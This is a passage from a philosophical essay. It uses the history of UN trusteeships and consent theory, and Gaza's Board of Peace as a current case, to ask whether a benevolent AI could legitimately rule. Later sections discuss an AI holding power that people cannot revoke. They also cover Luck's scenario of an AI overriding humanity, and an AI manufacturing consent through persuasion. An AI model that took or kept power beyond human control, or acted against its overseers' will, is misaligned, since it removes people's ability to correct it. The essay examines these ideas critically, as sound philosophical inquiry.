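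The simple percentages are less impressive. Of the negotiated peace treaties, 88 per cent lasted without a UN operation and 85 per cent lasted with one. Doyle attributes this to selection, since the UN tends to get the harder wars. Among agreements to share power, fewer than 68 per cent lasted without an operation and more than 78 per cent lasted with one. He concludes that the UN improves the quality of a peace more than its length. But selection could distort the second comparison as easily as the first, so the conclusion depends on Doyle and Sambanis's statistical analysis, which controls for dozens of other factors.

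King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, replicated the 2000 article's analysis and found that its central causal claim rests on counterfactuals too far from the data for any statistical method to support. They illustrate the general problem with an example about schooling. If one more year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, a straight-line model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000, even though nobody has ever had 50 extra years of education.

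The same thing can happen with civil wars. To estimate what the UN achieved in a very destructive war in a very poor country, a researcher has to compare it with similar wars that the UN stayed out of. If there are hardly any, the estimate depends mostly on the equation the researcher chose. King and Zeng showed that the estimated effect of UN intervention was highly sensitive to that choice. Their criticism does not settle whether UN operations help. The later data cover only five more wars, so they are unlikely to have solved the problem.

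Lake and Fariss (2014), in *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, matched countries under trusteeship with comparable countries that were not, using public services to measure state capacity. They found no evidence that the countries under trusteeship developed greater capacity or provided better services. They argue that earlier theories predicted success because those theories overlooked the self-interest of trustees and local politicians.

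This is the most direct test of the third premise, but failing to find a benefit does not prove there was none, especially when trusteeships are so rare. *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (Fearon and Laitin, 2004) lists only five UN transitional administrations (Namibia, Cambodia, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor) among about 45 peacekeeping missions since 1988. According to Krasner and Risse, Lake and Fariss's data include missions that needed the host country's consent as well as those that did not, so they probably cover many that never governed anyone.

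Krasner and Risse contrast this result with Matanock's analysis, which found that missions with the host's consent significantly reduced violence. They think agreements work better than imposition partly because local leaders who have accepted the terms are more likely to support the work. That is plausible, but Matanock measured violence, whereas Lake and Fariss measured services. A government able to negotiate terms may also be functioning better to begin with.

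Newer research has finer data but concerns ordinary peacekeepers. Jing-Rong Zeng's *In Search of Lost Peace* (2025) combines the locations of UN peacekeepers in Africa with records of individual conflict events. Peacekeepers lastingly reduced the likelihood of conflict, but deaths from conflict eventually rose after phased withdrawals. Satellite images of night lights, a common proxy for economic activity, showed little sign that peace had revived local economies.

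The evidence that outsiders can reduce fighting is stronger than the evidence that they can leave a working state behind. For people caught in a civil war, less fighting may matter more than anything else a government could give them.

### The case for neotrusteeship

Fearon and Laitin argue that the world needs foreign administrations, and that in the 1990s they worked much better than people generally realise. Their term "neotrusteeship" means rule by a mixture of foreign powers, international organisations and local institutions. Unlike the old imperial powers, the foreigners usually want to leave as soon as they can.

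The argument begins with why there are so many civil wars. In a study of 161 countries since 1945, Fearon and Laitin found that civil wars broke out at a fairly steady rate but ended more slowly, so they accumulated. The best predictors of civil war were conditions that help rural guerrillas, such as poverty, mountainous terrain and a large population. After allowing for income, Fearon and Laitin found no link between civil war and ethnic diversity, inequality or a lack of democracy. They suspect that grievances are too common to distinguish countries that have civil wars from those that don't.

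If the main danger is a state too weak to police its own countryside, mediators can settle a political quarrel without removing that danger. Peacekeepers who want to leave without the war restarting then have to build a state, whatever their original orders were.

Fearon and Laitin next ask who would pay. Suppose a collapsed state costs each of five powers $3 billion, through refugees, smuggling and terrorism, and that rebuilding it would cost $10 billion. No power would spend $10 billion to save $3 billion, but together they could spend $10 billion to save $15 billion. In general, if each of *n* powers loses *b* and the remedy costs *c*, all of them gain by sharing the cost whenever *c* is more than *b* but less than *nb*.

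This reasoning explains why outsiders would gain from trusteeship. Fearon and Laitin also point to the suffering civil war causes, but their argument that the governed would gain assumes the alternative is anarchy or misrule. It therefore does not apply to places that already have a functioning government.

Fearon and Laitin also describe practical difficulties. Few countries want to risk their soldiers, nobody clearly oversees the trustees, and trustees find it hard to leave. Coordination is also difficult. A US officer told them that 458 non-governmental organisations had registered with his office in Bosnia in 1999. They recommend that one major power lead each mission in a collapsed state, and that the country later repay part of the cost from its own taxes.

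### Eastern Slavonia and Brčko

Doyle cites Eastern Slavonia among the successes, as do Fearon and Laitin. The local Serbs had held the region since 1991. In November 1995, three months after the Croatian army retook most of the other Serb-held land, they agreed to give it up. The agreement limited UN rule to two years. Jacques Klein, an American diplomat, ran the administration with some 5,000 troops. The Serb forces disarmed in mid-1996, the region voted in April 1997, and Croatia took full control in January 1998. The war has not resumed.

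Doyle groups Eastern Slavonia with East Timor as places where conditions were so bad that the UN needed strong legal powers and a large, well-equipped force. He also credits the foreign governments that brokered the agreement and the international commission that monitored it. Fearon and Laitin class Croatia among the easier cases because its state still functioned. Both descriptions are accurate, since relations between Serbs and Croats were bad enough to require soldiers, but Croatia had ministries, courts and tax offices ready to take over. Klein, who later led the UN mission in Bosnia, told The American Prospect that in Bosnia "we're trying to turn a province into a country". In Eastern Slavonia he only had to return a region to an existing country.

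Peace did less to bring Serbs and Croats together. Many Serbs left the region around the time of the handover, and in the town of Vukovar, Serb and Croat pupils continued to attend separate classes.

Foreign officials attempted more in Brčko, a river port in northern Bosnia. It sits in the narrow corridor that joins the two parts of Republika Srpska, the Serb half of the country. The negotiators at Dayton could not agree on who should have it, so they left the decision to an arbitral tribunal chaired by an American, Roberts Owen. The tribunal created the post of supervisor in 1997, and in 1999 it made the area a self-governing district that belongs to both halves of Bosnia.

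The first supervisor, Robert Farrand, lived in the town and could issue binding orders. Doyle writes that he "became law and order" with the help of a US cavalry battalion. Under the supervisors, the district built a police force and courts staffed by members of all three main ethnic groups. In 2001 a supervisor imposed a law that put children from all three groups in the same schools, which is unusual in Bosnia.

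The supervisor of Brčko had advantages over the High Representative. He governed one district rather than a whole country, and if either half of Bosnia seriously obstructed the award, the tribunal could give the district to the other half. The district had no elected assembly until 2004, when many of the ethnic parties that dominate the rest of Bosnia did well there too. Supervision ended in practice in 2012 without a return to violence, although the tribunal remained in existence in case of trouble.

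Outsiders in both places had a small territory, plenty of force and an outcome that a treaty or tribunal had already fixed. Eastern Slavonia also fits the argument in *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* that foreign rule depends heavily on the capacity a society already has. Occupation worked in Germany and Japan, whose governments had just shown they could organize a total war, and has worked worst in the societies thought to need it most. An AI with its own knowledge and administrators might depend less on local institutions, but the historical successes are poor evidence of what it could do without such institutions.

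### Phosphate on Nauru

Nauru is a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres, much of which was once covered in phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. In 1945, United Nations records still listed it as a mandate held jointly by Britain, New Zealand and Australia, with Australia as administrator. The three governments had agreed in 1919 to mine the phosphate through a joint commission and sell it to their own farmers at cost. The Nauruans received royalties, but much less than they could have earned at the world price. By 1967 the miners had stripped about a third of the phosphate land down to bare limestone pinnacles.

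In the early 1960s Australia offered to resettle the whole population of Nauru on Curtis Island, off Queensland. The Nauruans declined because they wanted to remain a separate people with their own government. They became independent in 1968.

In 1989 Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice for the cost of restoring the land mined before July 1967. Australia objected that the UN had already ended the trusteeship, and that Britain and New Zealand, its partners, were not parties to the case. In June 1992 the Court rejected these objections and allowed the main claim to proceed. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million without accepting liability, so the Court never decided whether Australia had broken its duties as a trustee.

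The mining harmed the Nauruans because the trustees wanted cheap fertiliser. A well-aligned AI might give some weight to Australian farmers' interests, but it would be very unlikely to ruin an island to lower their costs. Self-rule did not protect Nauru's wealth either, since its own governments carried on mining after independence and lost most of the proceeds through overspending and bad investments.

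The offer of resettlement is harder to classify. It may have been good in material terms, but the Nauruans cared more about remaining a separate people, and better houses or jobs would not have met that objection.

### Which failures a better ruler would avoid

Self-interest also damaged missions in places without phosphate. Fearon and Laitin infer from their own interviews and the Brahimi report, the UN's 2000 review of its peacekeeping, that Western governments sometimes gave the UN a crisis with too little money to handle it. The governments could then appear to be acting and leave the UN with the blame. The UN Secretary-General had reason to understate what a mission needed, in the hope that the Security Council would enlarge it once it was visibly failing. A ruler that aimed only at people's good would not underfund a mission or understate its needs for these reasons.

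Ignorance caused other failures. Fearon and Laitin write that trustees have no workable theory of how to build a state where almost nothing functions. An AI might develop such a theory, and it could probably keep track of 458 organisations.

But some problems come from how other people respond to a helpful ruler. Fearon and Laitin think that foreign troops can discourage the local leaders they keep in power from building a state. If a leader invests more in police and administration, the troops may leave sooner, and the new security forces will empower more potential rivals. As with Mill's worry about passivity, a more dependable protector, such as an AI, could make the problem worse.

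Krasner and Risse describe a related problem. When a trustee provides good services, the government that follows may lose support because it cannot match them. The trustee's competence causes this problem, so greater competence could make it worse.

Well-meaning administrators also tend to take more power than they need, which Ford and Oppenheim (2008), in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship?*, call "authority creep". UN administrators in Kosovo and East Timor had difficult mandates and little time. They tended to use the discretion in their mandates to decide alone rather than accept the delays of governing by consensus with local politicians. In Ford and Oppenheim's view, this risks weakening local leaders' reasons to cooperate. Administrators don't have to be greedy or foolish for this to happen. For an AI that could draft a sound law in a minute, a parliament's year of debate would be an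 even longer delay by comparison.

A capable enough AI might foresee this and hold back, for example by making its help depend on local progress, as Fearon and Laitin's repayment plan is meant to do. It would then have to withhold some of the benefits that were supposed to justify its rule. It could instead stay, and people might have peace and excellent services for as long as it ran. Judged by services alone, that would be better than any trustee has achieved, but it would break the promise of eventual self-rule that trustees have used to justify their power.

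## Who consented, and to what

Estlund asks what makes the ruler boss. If a population had agreed to outside rule, as his patient agrees to an operation, that agreement would be a simple answer. Trustees have often claimed such agreement, but they have meant several things by it.

A patient who signs a form gives actual consent. If she says nothing but rolls up her sleeve for the needle, she gives tacit consent, meaning her conduct counts as agreement. A surgeon who operates on a woman knocked unconscious in a car crash relies on hypothetical consent, the assumption that she would agree if she were conscious. If she wakes up and thanks the surgeon, that is later consent.

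Hypothetical consent justifies an emergency operation on an unconscious patient because nobody can ask her. If she wakes and refuses a second operation, the surgeon may not go ahead on the ground that she would agree if she were better informed. Tacit consent requires a real chance to refuse. The philosopher David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Consent given afterwards cannot authorise what has already been done, and it proves little if the ruler produced it, as a government that runs the schools or an AI that is very good at persuasion can do.

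A signed consent form covers only the operation it describes, and only if the right person signed it. International law is loose about who must consent to an international administration. Sicilianos distinguishes administrations that the UN set up with the full consent of the "interested parties", which he takes to be states or non-state entities, from those that the Security Council imposed under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its power to deal with threats to peace. Most were set up with consent. But an interested party can be a government or an armed movement, and neither procedure requires anyone to ask the inhabitants.

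### What governments signed

The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia negotiated the Dayton agreement at an American air base in November 1995 and signed it in Paris the next month. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs, whose own leaders at first rejected the terms. Bosnia held no referendum on the agreement, although one of its annexes was the country's new constitution.

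The signatories requested a High Representative to "facilitate the Parties' own efforts" to carry out the agreement. They did not request the Bonn powers, which came two years later. The usual defence is that they had also made the High Representative the final authority on what the civilian provisions meant, so he was entitled to read these powers into them. This stretches their consent a long way. If I let my accountant settle disputes about the wording of our contract, I haven't agreed that he may sell my house. Anyone who gives an AI a broadly worded mandate and lets it interpret that mandate would face the same problem, even if the AI interpreted it in good faith.

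Bosnians have voted in elections under the Dayton constitution since 1996, but this is weak evidence that they tacitly consented to the whole arrangement. No ballot offered them a Bosnia without a High Representative, and people who didn't vote lived under his decisions too. There is slightly better evidence of later consent. In 2000 a High Representative imposed the law that created Bosnia's state court, and in 2002 the Bosnian parliament adopted it. This suggests that many politicians had come to accept the court, but it doesn't show that they accepted his power to impose it, especially as imposed laws typically stayed in force until parliament passed them "without amendments and with no conditions attached".

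In Kosovo, consent came from Belgrade, where Milošević and the Serbian parliament accepted the international terms on 3 June 1999, after ten weeks of NATO bombing. The Security Council established the UN mission a week later. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it through force that violated the UN Charter, and NATO had bombed without the Council's authorisation. The Council avoided much of this difficulty by acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which meant the mission did not legally depend on Belgrade's agreement.

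That agreement was flawed both because Belgrade made it under duress and because it did so on behalf of people it had just expelled. About nine in ten people in Kosovo were Albanian, and Serbian forces had driven out about 800,000 of them that spring. Most Kosovo Albanians were glad to see Serbian rule end and the UN arrive, but they had no say in the new administration's powers. They wanted independence, while the Council had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and given the mission no end date.

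East Timor comes closest to popular consent. On 30 August 1999, with a turnout above 98 per cent, 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. The alternative on the ballot was separation, and the ballot did not mention a UN official with all legislative and executive authority. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, had agreed in May that authority would pass to the UN if voters rejected autonomy, so a careful voter could have expected some form of UN rule. Many Timorese probably preferred that to any other way out of Indonesia. But they had voted only for separation, and the UN decided how much power it needed during the transition.

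The international lawyer Gregory Fox's phrase "constructed consent" fits agreements that outsiders help to produce and then cite as the source of their own authority. Cambodia is a mild example. Four warring factions formed a Supreme National Council in 1990 under a plan drawn up by the permanent members of the Security Council, and the next year that council delegated to the UN all the powers it needed to carry out the peace agreement. The factions had real followings, so their consent was more than a formality, but the council existed largely because the UN needed a body that could grant it authority. A benevolent AI could construct consent in a similar way without lying, by deciding which citizens to consult, when, and on what question.

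### Gaza and the Board of Peace

All these problems recur in Gaza, where the UN Security Council noted in Resolution 2803 that "the parties have accepted" the peace plan. The parties were Israel and Hamas. In October 2025 they signed only the plan's first phase, according to EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'*, which adds that the Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution. Hamas denounced it, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803*. The Authority had not governed Gaza since 2007, and Palestinians had last elected a parliament in January 2006, so when the resolution passed, no Gazan under 37 had ever voted in a parliamentary election.

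If Hamas delayed or rejected the plan, reconstruction and aid were still to go ahead in whatever areas the Israeli army handed to an international force. That is a reasonable way to keep an armed group from blocking help for two million people, but it also means that the organisers were not relying on the consent they cited.

The resolution gives the Board powers well beyond supervision and rebuilding, including setting up agencies to deliver aid, manage the movement of people in and out of Gaza, and carry out "any such additional tasks as may be necessary". The stabilisation force it guides may use "all necessary measures". In return, the Council asked for a written report every six months.

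Magid, in *Full text*, published the Board's charter in The Times of Israel. It gives one man most of the control:

- Donald Trump is chairman by name, separately from his role as US representative. He serves until he resigns or the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated, and he designates his own successor.
- He alone invites member states. He can also remove them, unless two-thirds of the members object.
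- Members vote, one state one vote, but their decisions need his approval.
- He selects and can dismiss the Executive Board, may veto its decisions at any time, and is the final authority on what the charter means.
- Members serve for up to three years unless he renews their term. The limit does not apply to states that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year.

The Board of Peace's charter never mentions Gaza. It gives the Board no jurisdiction inside a member state unless that state agrees. The Board's *Members* page lists 28 states, including Israel, but no Palestinian representative. The people of Gaza, the only population the Board has a UN mandate to govern, therefore lack the consent requirement that protects members such as Albania and Mongolia.

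Palestinians do sit on the body meant to run daily services, the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza. *Welcome to the jungle*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, describes an expected 16 or 17 commissioners, all originally from Gaza and led by Ali Shaath. They report to the Board through its High Representative, Mladenov. In its *NCAG Mission Statement* (2026), the committee traces its authority to Resolution 2803 and "President Donald J. Trump's 20-Point Peace Plan", and places itself under the Board's guidance.

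The idea for the committee has Palestinian origins, however. In October 2024, at talks in Cairo, Palestinian factions agreed to create a similar committee under the Palestinian Authority. The Wikipedia article *National Committee for the Administration of Gaza* reports that the factions also agreed on the present members, whom Israel then vetted. If so, the committee has more consent behind it than the Board does. But it answers to Trump, not to a Palestinian government as the factions had agreed in Cairo.

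### The case for the Board, and against it

The Board's defenders appeal to the Council's authority, to the emergency and to the time limit. States that join the UN agree in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, and no Council member voted against this one. The US representative warned that "a vote against this resolution is a vote to return to war", and Panama's said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", according to *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), the UN's summary of the meeting. Algeria also voted in favour, hoping that the force would make a full Israeli withdrawal possible. UN officials have continued to support the plan, and in August 2026 the UN's acting coordinator for the Middle East peace process called for its full implementation, according to *This Week in DPPA* (2026), a bulletin from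 the UN's political department.

The argument from advance agreement does not fully apply to Gaza, because Palestine is a UN observer, not a member. A better argument is that Gaza, like an unconscious patient, needed help before anyone could ask for consent. A fair election was hardly possible in the autumn of 2025, among ruins and armed men. But Palestinians could still express their views, and the factions had already agreed on the outline of an interim government. Pakistan's representative, who voted for the resolution, said that "peace cannot be achieved in bypassing the Palestinians" and complained that proposals from several delegations, including a central role for the Palestinian Authority, were left out of the text.

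The time limit is firmer than Kosovo's, since the Board's authorisation expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it. The return of Palestinian government has no date and depends on the Authority having "satisfactorily completed" its reforms, and the resolution does not settle who decides that. Guyana's representative objected to preconditions "that are not measurable".

The international lawyer Ralph Wilde objects to foreign administration of Gaza on any terms. In Middle East Eye's *Why the Trump-Blair Gaza plan is unlawful*, on the plan as first proposed, he argues that trusteeship divides the world into adult and childlike peoples, and that the right of self-determination abolished this division. Wilde represented the Arab League before the International Court of Justice in 2024. He reads the Court's advisory opinion of that year as holding that Palestinians are entitled to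 be free of Israel's occupation because they have a right to rule themselves, whether or not Israel treats them badly. The same reasoning would exclude any foreign administration, "however ostensibly 'humanitarian' and time-limited".

The Court was ruling on Israel's presence, so the extension to an international body is Wilde's own. The extension is natural if the outsiders rule without consent, but less convincing where a people freely invites an outside administration for a fixed period, because the invitation could itself be an exercise of self-determination. Wilde's argument therefore makes consent more important, and Gaza has not consented. The argument also applies directly to a benevolent AI, because good treatment doesn't end an entitlement that didn't depend on bad treatment.

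Better drafting could meet Janelle Diller's objections in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026). Diller accepts that the UN may work through willing outside bodies, but finds few safeguards or monitoring measures in Resolution 2803 and serious uncertainty about who would be legally responsible for harm. She contrasts the Board with a parallel effort that began in the UN General Assembly, in which more than 90 states and organisations, and the Palestinian Authority, have held ten meetings. The journalist Ayesha Naz goes further in JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) and argues that the Council lent its authority to a body it did not create, does not staff and cannot review. Naz reports that only 28 of 62 invited states had joined by July 2026.

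In October 2026, Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, called the Board "wrong from the very beginning", according to Aqil (2026), in *Board of Peace cannot deliver Palestinian self-determination*. Whatever good intentions some members may have had, she said, the Board was wrong because it let Israel go on making excuses for unlawful conduct. Her complaint is that even a well-meant administration can serve as cover for someone else.

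Not everyone accepts that the Board's motives are good. At the Council meeting, Russia's representative warned of a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments, although Russia has its own interests in saying so. The plan also promises a special economic zone and government "conducive to attracting investment", which could mean jobs for Gazans, profits for outsiders or both. Gaza is therefore a poor test of benevolent rule without consent, because people who reject the Board can also reject its claim to benevolence.

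In its second report to the Council, in November 2026, the Board gave a bleak account of its first year and warned that the ceasefire might collapse (Cornwell, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*). It predicted "another winter in tents and rubble" for Gazans (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*). Israel was restricting shelter materials and equipment, had not let the Palestinian committee into Gaza, and had not made the decisions needed to train and deploy a Palestinian police force. Hamas had not disarmed. A source close to the Board told i24NEWS that the Board might "return the keys to the UN" (*Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN*, 2026).

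Lee and Magdy (2026) report in *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* that at the end of the month Israel agreed to admit a first pilot of the stabilisation force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda. Israel also said that no reconstruction would begin until Hamas had disarmed. In practice the Board has needed the consent of the two armed parties at every step, because either can block it, while ordinary Gazans have no power to admit or block it.

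### What would count as consent to an AI

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, test the governance of AI against explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, using the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They find that it falls short on accountability, participation and protection from coercion, among other things, and conclude that none of the five theories is enough on its own. They study AI as companies and governments run it today. A well-aligned AI that governed might protect rights and treat people fairly, but someone would still have to show that people had agreed to its rule.

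Using an AI service is weak evidence of consent to be governed by it. A man who asks a chatbot how to fill in his tax return has accepted some advice, which does not give the chatbot the right to set his tax rate. When a benefits office uses an AI to decide claims, claimants have no other office to go to, much like Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

An elected government that delegates powers to an AI has a much better claim. Voters routinely accept that ministers will hand decisions to central banks and regulators they have never heard of. The claim is strongest if the government announced the plan before the election and could still review the AI's decisions and take the powers back. If it couldn't, the delegation would resemble the one Naz describes, in which the body that lends the authority no longer sees how it is used.

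Opinion polls can show that people like the idea. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Views may have changed a good deal in either direction since then, but the wording of the question matters more. It concerned only some seats, in a parliament that would presumably still have human members, and respondents were not told whether anyone could later remove the algorithm. Many may simply have been expressing their opinion of politicians. A poll of this kind measures sociological legitimacy at best, and nobody who answers one expects the answer to bind them.

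Hypothetical consent has attracted more interest among people who think about very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred has good reason to give him box B. The AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes converged.

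Yudkowsky was describing a goal for an AI, not arguing for its right to rule, but the goal could easily be used to argue for that right, since the AI would do only what we would all agree to. The argument is persuasive in Fred's case because he can open the box and see. But Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolated wish could lie at a great "distance" from the present person, who might find it bewildering even after hearing the explanation. At that distance, the person who agrees is someone else, whom the AI has inferred. Conitzer's council for counterfactual ant preferences was in this position.

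Fred, like a patient who has woken up, can answer for himself, so the helper can tell him about the diamond and let him choose again. If he still wants box A, perhaps because his daughter painted it, the helper has learned something about what he values. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Predicting what people would agree to may be a very good way for an AI to decide what to propose, and in an emergency it may have to be enough, but it doesn't replace asking people who can answer.

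### A vote that nobody can take back

Suppose, then, that an AI has actual consent of the best kind. A country with ten million adults has tested the AI for years, and outside auditors have found nothing wrong. The country holds a referendum on whether the AI should make all laws from now on, with no procedure for removing it. Both sides get equal time on television, nobody cheats, threatens or misleads anyone, and everybody understands what the vote is about. Eight million people vote, 5.2 million of them in favour.

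In *On Liberty*, Mill considered a similar choice by one person, a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill generally wanted people left alone to make their own choices, so he had to explain why the law should refuse to enforce this contract. He answered that the principle of freedom cannot require that a man should be "free not to be free". We respect a man's choices out of regard for his liberty, Mill argued, and that regard gives us no reason to respect a choice to give up his liberty for good.

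Mill's argument about a man who sells himself into slavery also applies to the ballot, if the reason for respecting the ballot is that people should control their own government. The argument doesn't depend on the master being cruel, so it would still apply if the AI were kind.

A defender of the vote can reply that people often bind themselves, sometimes wisely. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, and Germany's constitution protects human dignity and democracy from amendment. But the sailors untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens, and the German clause protects later voters' power to choose their government, which the ballot in the example would remove. A better reply is that people value elections only because they tend to produce decent results, and not for the control they give over government. Mill's argument doesn't work against someone who believes this. But then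 the vote adds nothing to the justification, and the defender is again claiming that good results alone confer a right to rule.

The 2.8 million who voted no are in a worse position than Mill's slave, who at least chose his own fate. People who lose a democratic vote usually have to obey the result, partly because they can try again. The East Timorese who voted for autonomy in 1999 lost on that question more or less permanently, but they became voters in the new state, with the same say over its laws as everyone else. In the example, the losers never get another chance. They may have accepted majority rule as a way of making decisions year after year, but that doesn't mean they accepted that one majority could abolish it.

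The majority's consent also weakens over time. Suppose that each year 150,000 of the original voters die and the same number of young people come of age. After thirty years, 4.5 million of the ten million adults will have been too young to vote on the AI. If yes and no voters die at the same rate, about 2.9 million of the people who voted for it will still be alive, making up 29 per cent of adults. After 67 years, all of the original voters will have died.

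Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that this would throw property and public debts into confusion, and that the living could be taken to assent to an old law if they did not object to it. Most countries have in effect followed Madison. But silence counts as assent to an old law only because people who dislike the law can get it repealed. People under the AI in the example cannot do that, so their silence would not show that they assent.

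A well-aligned AI might see all this and offer to step down whenever a majority asked. That would be much better than the ballot as worded, and perhaps the AI would always keep its promise. But the population would still be relying on the AI to keep it, because nobody could force it to.

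## Whether a kind ruler leaves people free

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, holds that people who rely on an AI's promise to step down have already lost their freedom, even if they never have reason to regret relying on it. The tradition dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024), its best-known living theorist, identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. This objection does not depend on a ruler's motives or knowledge, so if it is sound, it applies to a well-aligned AI as much as to a colonial governor.

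### Power that a master never uses

On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. The first agent is able to interfere with the second.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the second agent could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that an agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving or manipulating someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, so a wise and fair ruler can hold arbitrary power.

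The standard Roman example is a slave with a kind master. Say the master lets him trade in the market and keep his earnings, and in thirty years never gives him an order he dislikes. The slave still does all this by permission, because the master could sell him tomorrow. Pettit's modern version is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to.

A master dominates his slave even if nobody ever interferes with the slave or harms him. Interference can also occur without domination. A woman with a gambling problem may tell her bank to block payments to casinos until she gives two days' notice. When the bank refuses a payment, it interferes with her choice, but she controls the interference. Harm can occur without domination too, as when a careless cyclist knocks her down but has no lasting power over her. Paternalism means interfering with someone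 for what one takes to be their own good, as a doctor does when he hides a bad test result so that a patient can enjoy her holiday. A master who never overrules his slave dominates him without being paternalistic.

Elected officials in Bosnia have been in a mild version of the slave's position. From 1997 the High Representative, a foreign diplomat, could dismiss them. Most were never dismissed, but a mayor who wanted to keep his job had to consider what the High Representative would tolerate.

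Almost anyone can interfere with almost anyone else in some way, so Pettit limits his definition with what he calls the eyeball test. People are free if law and custom protect them well enough, in the choices that matter most, that they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be absolute. A rich man may refrain from bullying his neighbours because they would shun him, and that can be enough. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel, so a ruler can dominate people without their knowing it. An AI that could secretly distort what people read would dominate them even if nobody noticed its power.

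### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster however lucky we were, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

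1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.

Two further premises support the third:

5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
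6. A friendly superintelligence could do that.

Someone might deny the sixth premise by arguing that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers. Sparrow replies that for a government's power to be compatible with freedom, the government must listen to its citizens and its power must also be "hostage to reason", so that citizens who find its justifications unconvincing can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would still make the final decisions however carefully it consulted them.

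Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God instead of an AI. The comparison requires only a God who is at least as powerful, knowing and good as the AI and who could intervene in human lives, even if God never does. People cannot overthrow such a God or meet God as an equal, and any intervention would follow God's judgement of their good rather than their own. So if Sparrow's premises are true, we should want God not to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence, whether or not they believe in God, has to reject at least one of those premises.

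Some people would accept the conclusion instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote that he hopes there is no God. People can also decide whether to put an AI in charge, whereas they can only wish for or against a God. But Luck is right that many people find a perfectly good supreme power comforting, and that Sparrow's argument gives them no reason to treat God and a friendly AI differently.

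Luck would give up the first premise. He imagines a future in which new technology has made humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. The attack goes ahead unless their AI is able to act against human interests, in which case it stops them. The future in which the AI stops the attack is clearly better, although the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as is compatible with a dominator who steps in only when that is right.

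The AI in this story protects aliens from humans, whereas trustees have claimed to rule people for their own good. Preventing atrocities does not normally require uncontrolled power, since a police force can do it while answering to a court. Uncontrolled power has an advantage only when everyone who might control it is in the wrong, and to produce such a case Luck has to imagine that all of humanity has been corrupted. His other example is parents. Anca Gheaus argues that they should keep some power to dominate their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. But Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

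Sparrow and Luck disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and Luck accepts that those people would lose some freedom. Luck is also not especially confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. Both treat domination as a real drawback, and they disagree mainly about how large the benefits would have to be to outweigh it.

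Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, object that Luck's approach is "highly problematic" if we understand how a superintelligent AI works, and worse if we don't. The second possibility is awkward for Luck because it brings back the difficulty with Raz's test, that people may be unable to tell a good AI from a convincing imitation. They could also do little about it if they guessed wrong.

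### An AI that cannot want to interfere

If developers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to act against people's interests, it might not dominate anyone. Sparrow makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. He argues that an AI that is certain never to want to hurt people still dominates them, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. But he also says people would be free under an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to hurt them. He doubts that such a machine would really be an agent, and doubts even more that anyone could build it.

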